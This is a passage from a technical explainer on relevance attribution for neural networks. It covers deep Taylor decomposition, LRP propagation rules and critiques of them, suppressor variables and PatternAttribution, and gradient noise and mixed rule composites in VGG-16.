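The z-B terms are never negative, because no pixel lies outside its range. In the digit images, a white pixel on a positive weight receives relevance. So does a black pixel on a negative weight, because a white pixel there would have counted against the digit. The rule can therefore assign relevance to blank space, though a black pixel on a positive weight receives none.

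### What the heatmaps showed

Montavon and colleagues compared four methods on the detector: sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by its squared derivative, a Taylor expansion of the whole network around its nearest root, and deep Taylor decomposition with the w-squared and z-B rules. All four put most of the relevance on the digit to detect and little on the distractor. The differences are in the details:

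- **Sensitivity analysis** gave uneven, incomplete heatmaps, with considerable relevance at the image border, where there is no information.
- **The nearest-root expansion** was selective but still missed parts of the digit.
- **The w-squared rule** looked similar but blurred, and its heatmaps did not quite line up with the strokes.
- **The z-B rule** was also blurred, but it covered the whole digit and lined up with it.

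The misalignment of the w-squared heatmaps is consistent with the rule's formula. Each hidden neuron spreads its relevance over the pixels in a fixed pattern set by its weights, and the image affects only how much relevance each neuron has to spread. The z-B rule also uses the pixel values to distribute relevance.

Plots of total pixel relevance against the network's output then showed that both deep Taylor rules conserved relevance, while the nearest-root expansion lost a large fraction of the score. Some of this loss was expected, because the "root" was the nearest point at which the score fell below a tenth of its original value. The rest occurred because a sum of ReLUs is convex, so a straight-line expansion around any point can only underestimate it. The comparison means little for sensitivity analysis, which doesn't divide up the score.

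This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The two deep Taylor rules conserve relevance and keep it positive by construction, so the plots mainly confirm that the code was correct. The claim that z-B heatmaps are better is based on visual inspection, and the paper reports no perturbation test. The w-squared rule was also at a disadvantage because it assumes unbounded inputs, while pixel values are bounded.

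In a supplement, Montavon and colleagues compared their deep Taylor rules with LRP's alpha-beta and epsilon rules. The best LRP parameters differed between networks, while the deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar on all of them without any tuning. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and had very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The paper left the reason for this advantage to future work.

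### From one layer to many

In the detector, the relevance of a hidden neuron equals its activation, which is a known function of the pixels. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it, so the function to expand is unknown. Montavon and colleagues replace it with a relevance model, a simple function that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations below it.

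They built two versions. The first is a small network of the same form as the detector, which learns to predict the relevance. Its biases depend on the relevances in the layer above and can't be positive, so they keep a unit switched off unless those relevances indicate that its feature matters. The propagation rules apply directly to this network and conserve relevance except for the prediction error.

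The second version needs no training, which makes it practical for large networks. It writes each relevance as $R_j = a_j c_j$ and holds the factor $c_j$ constant. If the layer above uses z-plus, the factor is

$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+\, \frac{R_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}.$$

A ReLU neuron multiplied by a positive constant is another ReLU neuron with rescaled weights. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the propagation rule, so it cancels and the one-layer rules carry over unchanged. The relevances in the layer below again have the form $a_i c_i$, so the argument repeats down to the input. The resulting recipe uses the w-squared or z-B rule in the first layer and z-plus in every other layer.

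The derivation depends on $c_j$ being nearly constant. Montavon, Samek and Müller argue in their tutorial that it is, because the activation $a_j$ affects $c_j$ only through two nested sums, which dilute its effect. This is plausible in a wide layer but fails in the small network. There z-plus assigns the whole score to $h_1$, so its factor is $(h_1 - 2h_2)/h_1$, which is 0.5 at the actual input and would be 0.6 if $h_1$ were 5 instead of 4. As a function of the inputs, the relevance of $h_1$ is the score itself, with slopes of −4 and 3. Holding the factor at 0.5 replaces these slopes with 1 and 0.5. With the root at $(0, 0)$, the relevances are then 1 and 1 instead of −4 and 6. Treating $c_j$ as constant is therefore what separates the method from gradient times input.

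The separation has a benefit. Montavon, Samek and Müller illustrate it with the larger of two non-negative numbers, computed by a ReLU network as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 \max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12 \max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12 \max(0, x_1 + x_2).$$

Gradient times input assigns all the relevance to the first number at $(3.01, 3)$ and all of it to the second at $(3, 3.01)$. Z-plus assigns 1.51 and 1.50 at the first point and 1.50 and 1.51 at the second, so the explanation changes as little as the input does.

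Montavon and colleagues tested the deep version on the two-digit task, with a second hidden layer added. The heatmaps from sensitivity analysis and the whole-network expansion became noisy and incomplete, while those from both relevance models resembled the one-layer detector's. The trained model conserved relevance almost exactly and the training-free one fully. The training-free model's heatmaps looked as good as the trained model's, which gives some support for the constant factor, but the comparison was only visual.

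They then applied the training-free recipe to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. The theory assumes there are no positive biases, but these networks have them, so the paper treats each one as an extra neuron that absorbs relevance. It also skips the normalisation layers. The heatmaps covered whole objects, including both frogs in one picture, whereas sensitivity analysis picked out a few pixels. When sheep stood against a background of the same colour, much of the relevance went to the background. The two networks produced similar heatmaps, which the paper counts as an advantage. The similarity could also be a warning sign, because heatmaps that depended mostly on the picture, rather than on the network, would look similar too.

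### How much the root point settles

The input domain narrows the choice of root but often does not determine it. The small network's other hidden neuron, $h_2 = \max(0, 3x_1 - x_2)$, equals 1 at the input $(1, 2)$, and we assume its relevance is also 1. Its roots are the points $(r, 3r)$, which give the inputs relevances of $3(1 - r)$ and $3r - 2$. If neither inputs nor relevances may be negative, $r$ can still lie anywhere between ⅔ and 1. At ⅔, $x_1$ gets all the relevance, as under z-plus. At 1, the root is $(1, 3)$ and $x_2$ gets all the relevance, because a larger $x_2$ would have switched the neuron off. The nearest root, $(0.7, 2.1)$, gives relevances of 0.9 and 0.1. All three explanations conserve relevance, have no negative relevances and use a root in the domain.

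For $h_1$, by contrast, the same requirements leave only the root $(0, 0)$, because both weights are positive and there is no bias. If inputs can be any real numbers, relevance may be negative, and no weight is zero, then any shares $q_i$ that add up to 1 are possible. The point $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - q_i R_j / w_{ij}$ is a root that produces them.

Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf examined what this freedom does to a whole network in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They apply Taylor's theorem layer by layer without holding any factor constant, and they distinguish two cases. In the first, the root of each layer stays where it is when the layer's input changes slightly. The relevances are then

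$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If the root is at zero and has no relevance, this is gradient times input. A fixed root is also a reasonable choice, since it saves searching for a new one at every input. The theory was supposed to give something more stable than the gradient, and in this case it gives the gradient back.

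In the second case the root moves with the input, and how it moves affects the relevance passed to the layer below. For example, the small network's output is $h_1 - 2h_2$. At the activations $(4, 1)$, z-plus uses the root $(2, 1)$, and $h_1$ receives a relevance of 2. If that root stays fixed, the relevance of $h_1$ is $h_1 - 2$, which doesn't depend on $h_2$. If it moves to $(2h_2, h_2)$, as it does under z-plus, the relevance is $h_1 - 2h_2$, which falls when $h_2$ rises. Both expressions equal 2 at the actual input, but the next expansion uses their slopes, which differ. Since the theory doesn't limit how a root may move, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it can justify virtually any explanation.

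Sixt and Landgraf also question whether the usual roots are valid. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which the gradient is constant. The expansion is exact only if the root and the input lie in the same region. They prove that the admissible region for a layer's root is never larger than the linear region of the network from that layer upwards. Working layer by layer therefore doesn't widen the choice of valid roots, and in deep networks these regions can be tiny.

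To see where the roots fall, Sixt and Landgraf built a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and non-positive biases, and drew 1,000 random inputs. Under the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, where the theory requires 100%. Points in different regions can have equal gradients, so 38.7% is an upper limit on the share of these roots that lie in the input's region. The other rules they tried, including LRP-0, w-squared and z-plus, also fell short of 100%. Of the gamma rule's root points, 13.85% gave exactly the same network output as the input, so they can't explain where that output came from. This network shows that the theory doesn't guarantee roots in the right region, but it is a poor guide to how often they leave it in a trained network. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to grow with depth.

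One of Sixt and Landgraf's objections seems less damaging. Montavon and colleagues keep biases at or below zero so that the origin is a root. Sixt and Landgraf reply that with a bias of −1 the neuron is off at the origin and has zero slope there, so the origin is useless for an expansion. But the one-layer derivation expands around the point where the neuron is about to switch off, using the slope on the active side. The rules therefore hold exactly as derived for one layer, and the problems begin with the constant factors that extend them to deeper layers.

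*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already made a similar critique, calling the theory an inappropriate foundation for LRP. The problem it addressed was that LRP heatmaps barely distinguish between classes. One possible cause was that the theory drops the higher-order terms of the expansion, but the paper proves that keeping them leads to the same rules.

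Five years before Sixt and Landgraf's paper, the theory's inventors, Montavon, Samek and Müller, recommended training networks to fit it, with biases at or below zero, sum-pooling or average-pooling layers instead of max-pooling, and few fully connected layers. They presented the deep Taylor rules as defaults and advised users who found the heatmaps disappointing to try more rules and choose by pixel flipping. In a 2019 overview, which Sixt and Landgraf quote, Montavon and colleagues went further and told users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". This is sensible advice, and a perturbation test can support a rule whatever its derivation, but in giving it they concede that the derivation doesn't determine which rule to use.

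Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. Smooth activation functions would remove the linear regions and allow a root anywhere, but expanding an $n$-layer network would then involve derivatives up to order $n$, whose behaviour is unclear. They also note that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a certain set of four axioms, while no comparable set singles out deep Taylor decomposition.

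### Rules from optimal transport

A derivation from November 2026 does without root points. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat relevance as a flow from the output to the inputs, conserved at every hidden neuron. Many flows satisfy this condition, and the theory selects the one that divides relevance most like a reference, a set of numbers $\rho_{ij}$ taken from the forward pass, one for each connection. The measure of similarity is relative entropy, which is zero if two divisions are identical and positive otherwise. For a non-negative reference and a positive score, the problem is

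$$\min \sum_j R_j\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left( \frac{R_{\cdot \leftarrow j}}{R_j} \,\Big\|\, \frac{\rho_{\cdot j}}{\sum_{i'} \rho_{i'j}} \right),$$

where KL stands for relative entropy and the dot runs over all inputs of neuron $j$. The unique solution is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\rho_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \rho_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The rule is z-plus if the reference consists of the positive contributions, alpha-beta if it is a weighted mix of positive and negative contributions, and LRP-0 if it consists of the raw contributions. References with negative entries need an extra condition on the signs.

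This does not remove the freedom that Sixt and Landgraf criticise. The minimum is always zero, because the flow can match the proportions of the reference exactly. For $h_1$, which has relevance 2, a reference of (2, 2) gives the z-plus scores of 1 and 1. Squared weights as the reference, (4, 1), give the w-squared scores of 1.6 and 0.4. An arbitrary reference of (9, 1) gives 1.8 and 0.2. The entropy is zero in all three cases. The formula is also the deep Taylor formula with $\rho_{ij} = v_i w_{ij}$, so choosing a reference amounts to choosing a search direction. Gibaru and Nyiri write that their theorem "does not select a canonical reference" and does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

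The measure of similarity is also a choice. Comparing whole flows connection by connection, rather than the division at each neuron, leads to a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. In one example, an input feeds two hidden neurons equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to a score of 5. Z-plus sends relevance of 4 through the first neuron, but the new rule sends 3.33 because it balances both layers. If the first neuron's activation becomes nine times as large and its outgoing weight one ninth as large, the network computes the same function. The new rule then sends 4.29 through that neuron, while z-plus still sends 4.

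The derivation answers the objections about roots. It needs no linear regions or constant factors, so it is exact at any depth. It also covers networks whose output jumps, such as those that send each input to one of several sub-networks. Requiring conservation at every neuron also repairs the alpha-beta rule, which had tripled the small network's score. Gibaru and Nyiri's version falls back to z-plus at neurons without negative contributions, and with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ the inputs now get −2 and 4.

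Their measurements on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, confirm that checking conservation isn't enough to choose between references. They blurred patches of 200 photographs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two score curves. A larger gap means a better ranking. All the rules conserved the score up to rounding error, yet the gap was 0.431 for z-plus, 0.329 for the new Sinkhorn rule and 0.053 for LRP-0, compared with about zero for a random ranking.

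The input domain still matters in this framework. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier, hidden values can be negative, which breaks the assumption behind z-plus. Some neurons receive only negative contributions, so z-plus has no positive contributions to divide their relevance among, and it lost 45% of the score in the median photograph. A variant that divides these neurons' relevance among their negative contributions conserved the score.

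## A linear model whose input contains a distractor

Choosing a rule by the input domain takes account of which values a layer can receive, but not of how those values arise. An input may consist mostly of noise that the network has learned to remove. The simplest case is a linear model with two inputs. The first contains the signal $s$ that the model should recover, mixed with a distractor $d$, a disturbance independent of $s$. The second contains only the distractor:

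$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

Here $x_1$ is like a microphone that picks up a speaker and a fan, and $x_2$ is like one that picks up only the fan. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It is useless on its own for predicting $s$, but it lets the model remove the noise from $x_1$.

### Relevance that follows the noise

With $s = 1$ and $d = 10$, the inputs are 11 and 10 and the output is 1. Gradient times input, and therefore LRP-0, gives (11, −10). The w-squared rule gives (0.5, 0.5), because both weights have the same size. Keeping only positive contributions gives (1, 0), which looks right. But if $d$ is −10, the contributions are −9 and 10, and the same rule gives (0, 1). All the relevance has moved to the input that contains no signal, although the signal, the model and the output are unchanged.

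The problem persists even without negative inputs, which lie outside the domain of z-plus. If $x_1 = d$ and $x_2 = d - s$, the model $x_1 - x_2$ still recovers $s$, and for $d = 10$ both inputs are positive. Z-plus then assigns all the relevance to $x_1$, which is pure noise.

The weights are misleading for a similar reason. To recover $s$, the model's output must change one-for-one with $s$ and not change with $d$. In the original example, increasing $s$ raises only $x_1$, so $w_1 = 1$. Increasing $d$ raises both inputs equally, so $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ and $w_2 = -1$. The weight on $x_2$ therefore depends only on how the distractor enters the data. If the second microphone recorded the fan at a tenth of the volume, the model would need a weight of −10 on $x_2$, and the w-squared rule would give $x_2$ 99% of the relevance.

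*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. The normal level of a disease marker may differ between the sexes even if the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex strongly influences the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

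### Each rule as a model of the data

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, propose choosing a rule by asking how the data arose. They treat a neuron's input as a signal part plus noise,

$$x = a\,s + n, \qquad w^\top a = 1, \qquad w^\top n = 0,$$

where the vector $a$, called the pattern, describes how the signal appears in the inputs. The noise has no effect on the output, so it is a root point. Choosing a root point therefore amounts to assuming which part of the input is noise, and each input's relevance is its weight times the part that remains.

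| Rule | Assumed noise, $d = 10$ | Assumed signal part | Relevance | Relevance if $d = -10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (11, 10) | (11, −10) | (−9, 10) |
| W-squared | (10.5, 10.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Positive contributions only | (10, 10) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| True split | (10, 10) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

LRP-0 fits data without noise. The w-squared rule fits data in which the signal varies along the weights, which it doesn't here because one weight serves only to cancel $d$. Kindermans and colleagues did not analyse the rule that keeps only positive contributions, but the same reading explains why it is unreliable. At $d = 10$ its root happens to equal the distractor, but at $d = -10$ the root is (−9, −9) and the distractor is (−10, −10).

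Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of added noise. The LRP-0 heatmaps were crisp on clean images, partly because the background pixels were zero, and deteriorated as the noise grew. Gradient saliency and two of their own rules changed much less. They used one small network and compared the heatmaps only by eye. They also point to earlier evidence that noise decreases towards the upper layers of a network, which would make LRP-0 safer there than near the input.

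### Estimating the pattern

The pattern can be estimated from data. Suppose the signal part of the input is $a\,y$, where $y = w^\top x$ is the neuron's sum. Whatever remains should be uncorrelated with $y$, since otherwise it would still contain some of the signal. This condition determines the pattern:

$$\mathrm{cov}[x - a y,\; y] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}[y]} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x]\,w}.$$

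For the two-input model, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$,

$$\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x]\,w = \sigma_s^2.$$

The pattern is therefore $(1, 0)$, however strong the distractor is.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues introduced this formula in 2014 for interpreting linear models of brain recordings. Kindermans and a larger group extended it to deep networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). Their PatternAttribution rule multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern:

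$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = w_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, R_j.$$

The rule conserves relevance because $w^\top a = 1$. In the example, it gives (1, 0) for every value of $d$. For a ReLU neuron, the pattern is estimated only from the inputs that activate it, since the neuron outputs zero for the others.

A companion method, PatternNet, propagates only the pattern backward, so it shows the estimated signal in each input instead of that input's share of the output. If $x_1$ were $2s + d$, the weights would be 0.5 and −0.5 and the pattern would be (2, 0). For $s = 1$, PatternNet would give (2, 0) and PatternAttribution would give (1, 0).

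PatternAttribution can assign negative relevance to an input that is positively correlated with the target. If $x_1 = 2s + d$ and $x_2 = s + d$, the model $x_1 - x_2$ still recovers $s$, and the pattern is (2, 1). For $s = 1$, the relevances are 2 and −1. The second is negative because the model subtracts $x_2$.

### Theory and benchmarks

In the two-input model the distractor cancels perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more realistic version, in which the noise in the two inputs is only correlated. They derived the best possible classifier, whose weights are proportional to

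$$w_1 = 1, \qquad w_2 = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71 after scaling to unit length. The suppressor gets a slightly larger weight than the only input related to the label. The pattern gives it exactly zero.

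Their analysis also covers a simple form of pixel flipping, which sets one weight to zero and measures how much the squared error grows. With the same numbers, the error grows by 1.02 when the informative input's weight is set to zero and by 0.25 when the suppressor's is. A perturbation test would therefore penalise PatternAttribution for ignoring the suppressor, so it can't show which explanation is right.

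*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists LRP and deep Taylor decomposition among the "suppressor attributors", on the grounds that their scores reduce to the weight vector in a linear model. That reason is inaccurate, since the weights here are (1, −1) and no rule in the table gives those scores. The label is still fair for LRP-0, which gives $x_2$ a non-zero score whenever $d$ is not zero.

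For the 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal lay in the two left corners and a distractor in the two upper corners, so any relevance in the right half of the image was a false positive. At the strongest signal level, a linear classifier was almost always correct, but LRP and deep Taylor decomposition gave the upper-right corner, which held only the distractor, about as much relevance as the upper-left, which held both. PatternNet and PatternAttribution separated the signal pixels from the others almost perfectly.

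Their heatmaps for single images, however, looked much like the average over all images and barely resembled the image they explained. This follows from the formula, because in a linear model the products $w_i a_i$ are fixed and the image affects only the total relevance, as with the w-squared rule.

Non-linear tasks are harder for explanation methods. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained networks to distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds, using 40,000 images per task. In one version they blurred the noise, which correlates neighbouring pixels and turns some background pixels into suppressors. Most of the sixteen methods they tested, including LRP, then performed worse. When the shapes could move and rotate over blurred noise, a simple edge detector that ignores the network beat nearly all of them. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the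 linear task and best on one non-linear task with fixed shapes, but worse when the shapes moved.

A possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried five such transformations on 8 by 8 versions of these images. Three of them brought the average scores close to those for uncorrelated noise, though the gains varied between explanation methods.

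The two-input model illustrates a likely reason whitening helps, and a drawback. If $s$ and $d$ both have variance 1, symmetric whitening produces the inputs $0.89s + 0.45d$ and $-0.45s + 0.89d$, and the model's weights become 0.89 and −0.45. These inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the pattern points along the weights, as the w-squared rule assumes. That rule and PatternAttribution then both assign the inputs relevance shares of 0.8 and 0.2. But the second input is no longer a pure distractor, because whitening has spread the signal over both inputs.

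The best-known success of LRP was exposing a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark is evidence of such reliance. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes.

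The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. In all three conditions, pixels under a watermark received about twice the average relevance. Across the networks for which the watermark was informative and those for which it was equally common in both classes, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 70% of the variation in this measure for LRP-ε and 67% for the alpha-beta rule. The training condition explained 3% for both. With the colour coding reversed, so that dark pixels had high values, LRP-ε gave the watermark less relevance than the same area without it, but the alpha-beta rule still gave it more. LRP-ε behaves here much like gradient times input, which depends directly on the pixel values.

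This is good evidence that a highlighted watermark does not prove a network learned to rely on it. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that attributions are largely independent of the model. The researchers took absolute values, which removes the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence against it. The watermark also affected networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on the set where most dogs had one, so a method that measures influence on the network should highlight the watermark there too.

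### Does cancelling noise deserve relevance?

The benchmarks count relevance on a suppressor as an error because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the target. The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the network, and $x_2$ influences the network's output. If the second microphone failed and read 0, the output would jump from 1 to 11. PatternAttribution does not reveal this risk, whereas the LRP-0 scores of 11 and −10 are exactly the amounts by which the output would fall if the corresponding input were zero. Kindermans and colleagues themselves note that LRP-0 is a valid decomposition of the function a ReLU network computes.

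An explanation based on patterns can also change with the data while the network stays the same. If $s$ and $d$ were correlated, with a covariance half the variance of $s$, the pattern for $y = x_1 - x_2$ would be (1.5, 0.5), and PatternAttribution would assign 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ at $s = 1$. This change is a defect for someone who wants to know what the network computes, but it makes sense for someone studying the data, because $x_2$ is now related to the signal.

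Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging. But they argue that correlated inputs can't vary independently, so changing one alone produces a case unlike the data the model was built for. This is a good reason not to read influence on the model as a fact about the world, but it is less persuasive when a sensor failure or tampering can change one input alone.

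The statistical definition has its own difficulty with features that matter only in combination. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the inputs $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, with the sign of $s_1 s_2$ as the label. The ideal model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its derivative with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is rarely zero. The paper's method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around the input, estimates a pattern from nearby data and gives $x_3$ an attribution of zero.

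But $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no association with the label on their own either, because $s_1$ is positive equally often for both labels. Under a strict reading of the definition, no input would be important. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes more generally that interactions between variables can create information that none of them carries alone. XAI-TRIS avoids the problem by also counting as important the features that are linked to the label by construction, which is possible only with synthetic data.

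The two sides are explaining different things. LRP-0 shows how the numbers in this input add up to the output, which an engineer needs to know to find out what could break the model. A scientist looking for a disease marker instead needs PatternAttribution, which shows which inputs carry the signal. In this model the w-squared rule shows neither, and the rule that keeps only positive contributions picks out the signal inputs only when the noise happens to have the right sign.

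## An image classifier: gradient noise and mixed rules in VGG-16

The noise in the two-input model came from the data. Deep networks also add noise, because their gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs, even when those inputs are clean. Much of the work on this problem uses VGG-16, which classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has thirteen convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the layer below, with the same weights for every patch. Three dense layers follow, in which each neuron receives input from the whole layer below. The usual remedy for the noise is a composite, which assigns different propagation rules to different layers.

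### Why deep gradients look like noise

A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the borders, and depth can multiply the regions. Two ReLUs are enough to compute a tent,

$$t(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Feeding the result into a second tent gives two peaks and four straight pieces. Ten tents in a row use only twenty ReLUs but produce 1,024 pieces, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. A single layer of twenty ReLUs could produce at most 21 pieces. The output of the ten tents stays between 0 and 1, yet moving the input by a thousandth usually reverses the sign of the gradient.

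The tents are an extreme case. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied ordinary networks with random weights. Their test network had one input, one output and hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons, and they computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted, so it was similar at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

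They also proved how quickly the similarity disappears. Let $c_j(x)$ be the derivative of the output with respect to neuron $j$ for the input $x$. Backpropagation computes the derivatives one layer down as

$$c_i(x) = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, c_j(x).$$

Suppose each layer has $N$ neurons and the weights have mean zero and variance $2/N$, a common starting point for training. Each of two typical inputs activates half of the neurons, and a quarter of the neurons are active for both. Products of different weights average to zero. The variance of the derivative is therefore multiplied by $N \cdot \tfrac{2}{N} \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$ at each layer, and the covariance between the derivatives for the two inputs by $N \cdot \tfrac{2}{N} \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$.

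VGG-16 has fifteen ReLU layers, two of them dense. The formula gives a correlation of ¼ just below the dense layers and 1/32,768 at the pixels. It describes fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Some of the effect remains in the trained VGG-16. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues fed the network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score.

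### Averaging the gradient or changing the rule

One remedy is to average the noise away. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon$ added, and integrated gradients averages it along a straight line from a reference input $\tilde{x}$:

$$\text{SmoothGrad: } \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \text{integrated gradients: } R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, dt.$$

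The scores from integrated gradients add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$. On the ten tents, both methods remove the noise. The average slope over an interval 0.1 wide lies between −10 and 10, because the output changes by at most 1 across it. Integrated gradients from the reference 0 gives exactly $f(x)$. But a computer can only compute the slope at a limited number of points, and 25 points spread over a thousand pieces would sample slopes of 1,024 and −1,024 almost at random.

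In their review, Samek and colleagues used 25 evaluations per image for integrated gradients, which made it about 35 times slower than LRP on VGG-16. They also compared the file sizes of the compressed heatmaps as a rough measure of how much detail a viewer has to take in. The heatmaps averaged 5,795 bytes for integrated gradients and 1,828 for LRP.

LRP is faster than averaging methods because it keeps the input fixed and smooths the backward pass itself. Unlike those methods, it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, as seen with z-plus on the small network. This is why LRP needs special handling for normalisation layers.

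### VGG-16 from the output to the pixels

Relevance starts at the logit of one class and passes through the dense layers first. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top of a network. They report that LRP-ε works well in the dense layers and the topmost convolutions. This fits the calculation above, because gradients near the output have passed through few ReLU layers and are still fairly smooth.

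The noise builds up in the convolutional layers. Many of their filters compare neighbouring positions, so positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, as they did when LRP-0 gave inflated scores on the small network. Samek and colleagues note that in a deep stack of such layers it can be difficult to identify each pixel's positive or negative effect. They find it more practical to give a group of pixels a joint score, which the gamma and alpha-beta rules do by favouring positive contributions.

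Pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, so the z-B rule replaces z-plus in the first layer. The flat rule is an alternative that divides a neuron's relevance evenly among all its inputs. It shows which patch fed into a neuron but not which pixels within that patch mattered. Using it in several of the lowest layers produces coarser heatmaps. It would be useless in a dense layer because every neuron below would receive the same share.

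Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that this kind of composite had spread without anyone measuring its benefit. Later studies vary the details. For example, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, let $\gamma$ decay exponentially across the convolutional layers. A theoretical paper, *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), still uses the older type of composite.

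| Part of VGG-16 | Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Binder and colleagues | *Normalized Relevance Measure* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layers | LRP-0 or LRP-ε | LRP-0 | LRP-ε |
| Convolutions | Alpha-beta, α = 1 or 2 | Gamma, from 1.0 to 0.01 | Z-plus |
| Pixels | Flat | Z-B | Flat |

### What a single rule does

With LRP-0 in every layer, the heatmap equals gradient times input and has all the gradient's noise. Adding a small $\epsilon$ changes little, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues left LRP-ε out of their results table because its scores were identical to those of LRP-0.

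With the alpha-beta rule in every layer, the heatmaps are smooth but hardly depend on the class. For a picture of a cat and a Bernese mountain dog, Kohlbrenner and colleagues got nearly the same heatmap for "tiger cat" as for the dog. Switching only the dense layers to LRP-ε or LRP-0 separated the two animals.

The alpha-beta rule can also reverse the sign of an explanation, because it assumes positive outputs and a logit can be negative. Suppose a logit of −2 is the sum of contributions of 3 and −5 from two neurons. Z-plus ignores the −5 and assigns the whole −2 to the neuron that contributed 3, so evidence for the class appears as evidence against it. LRP-0 assigns each neuron its own contribution, 3 and −5.

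### Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

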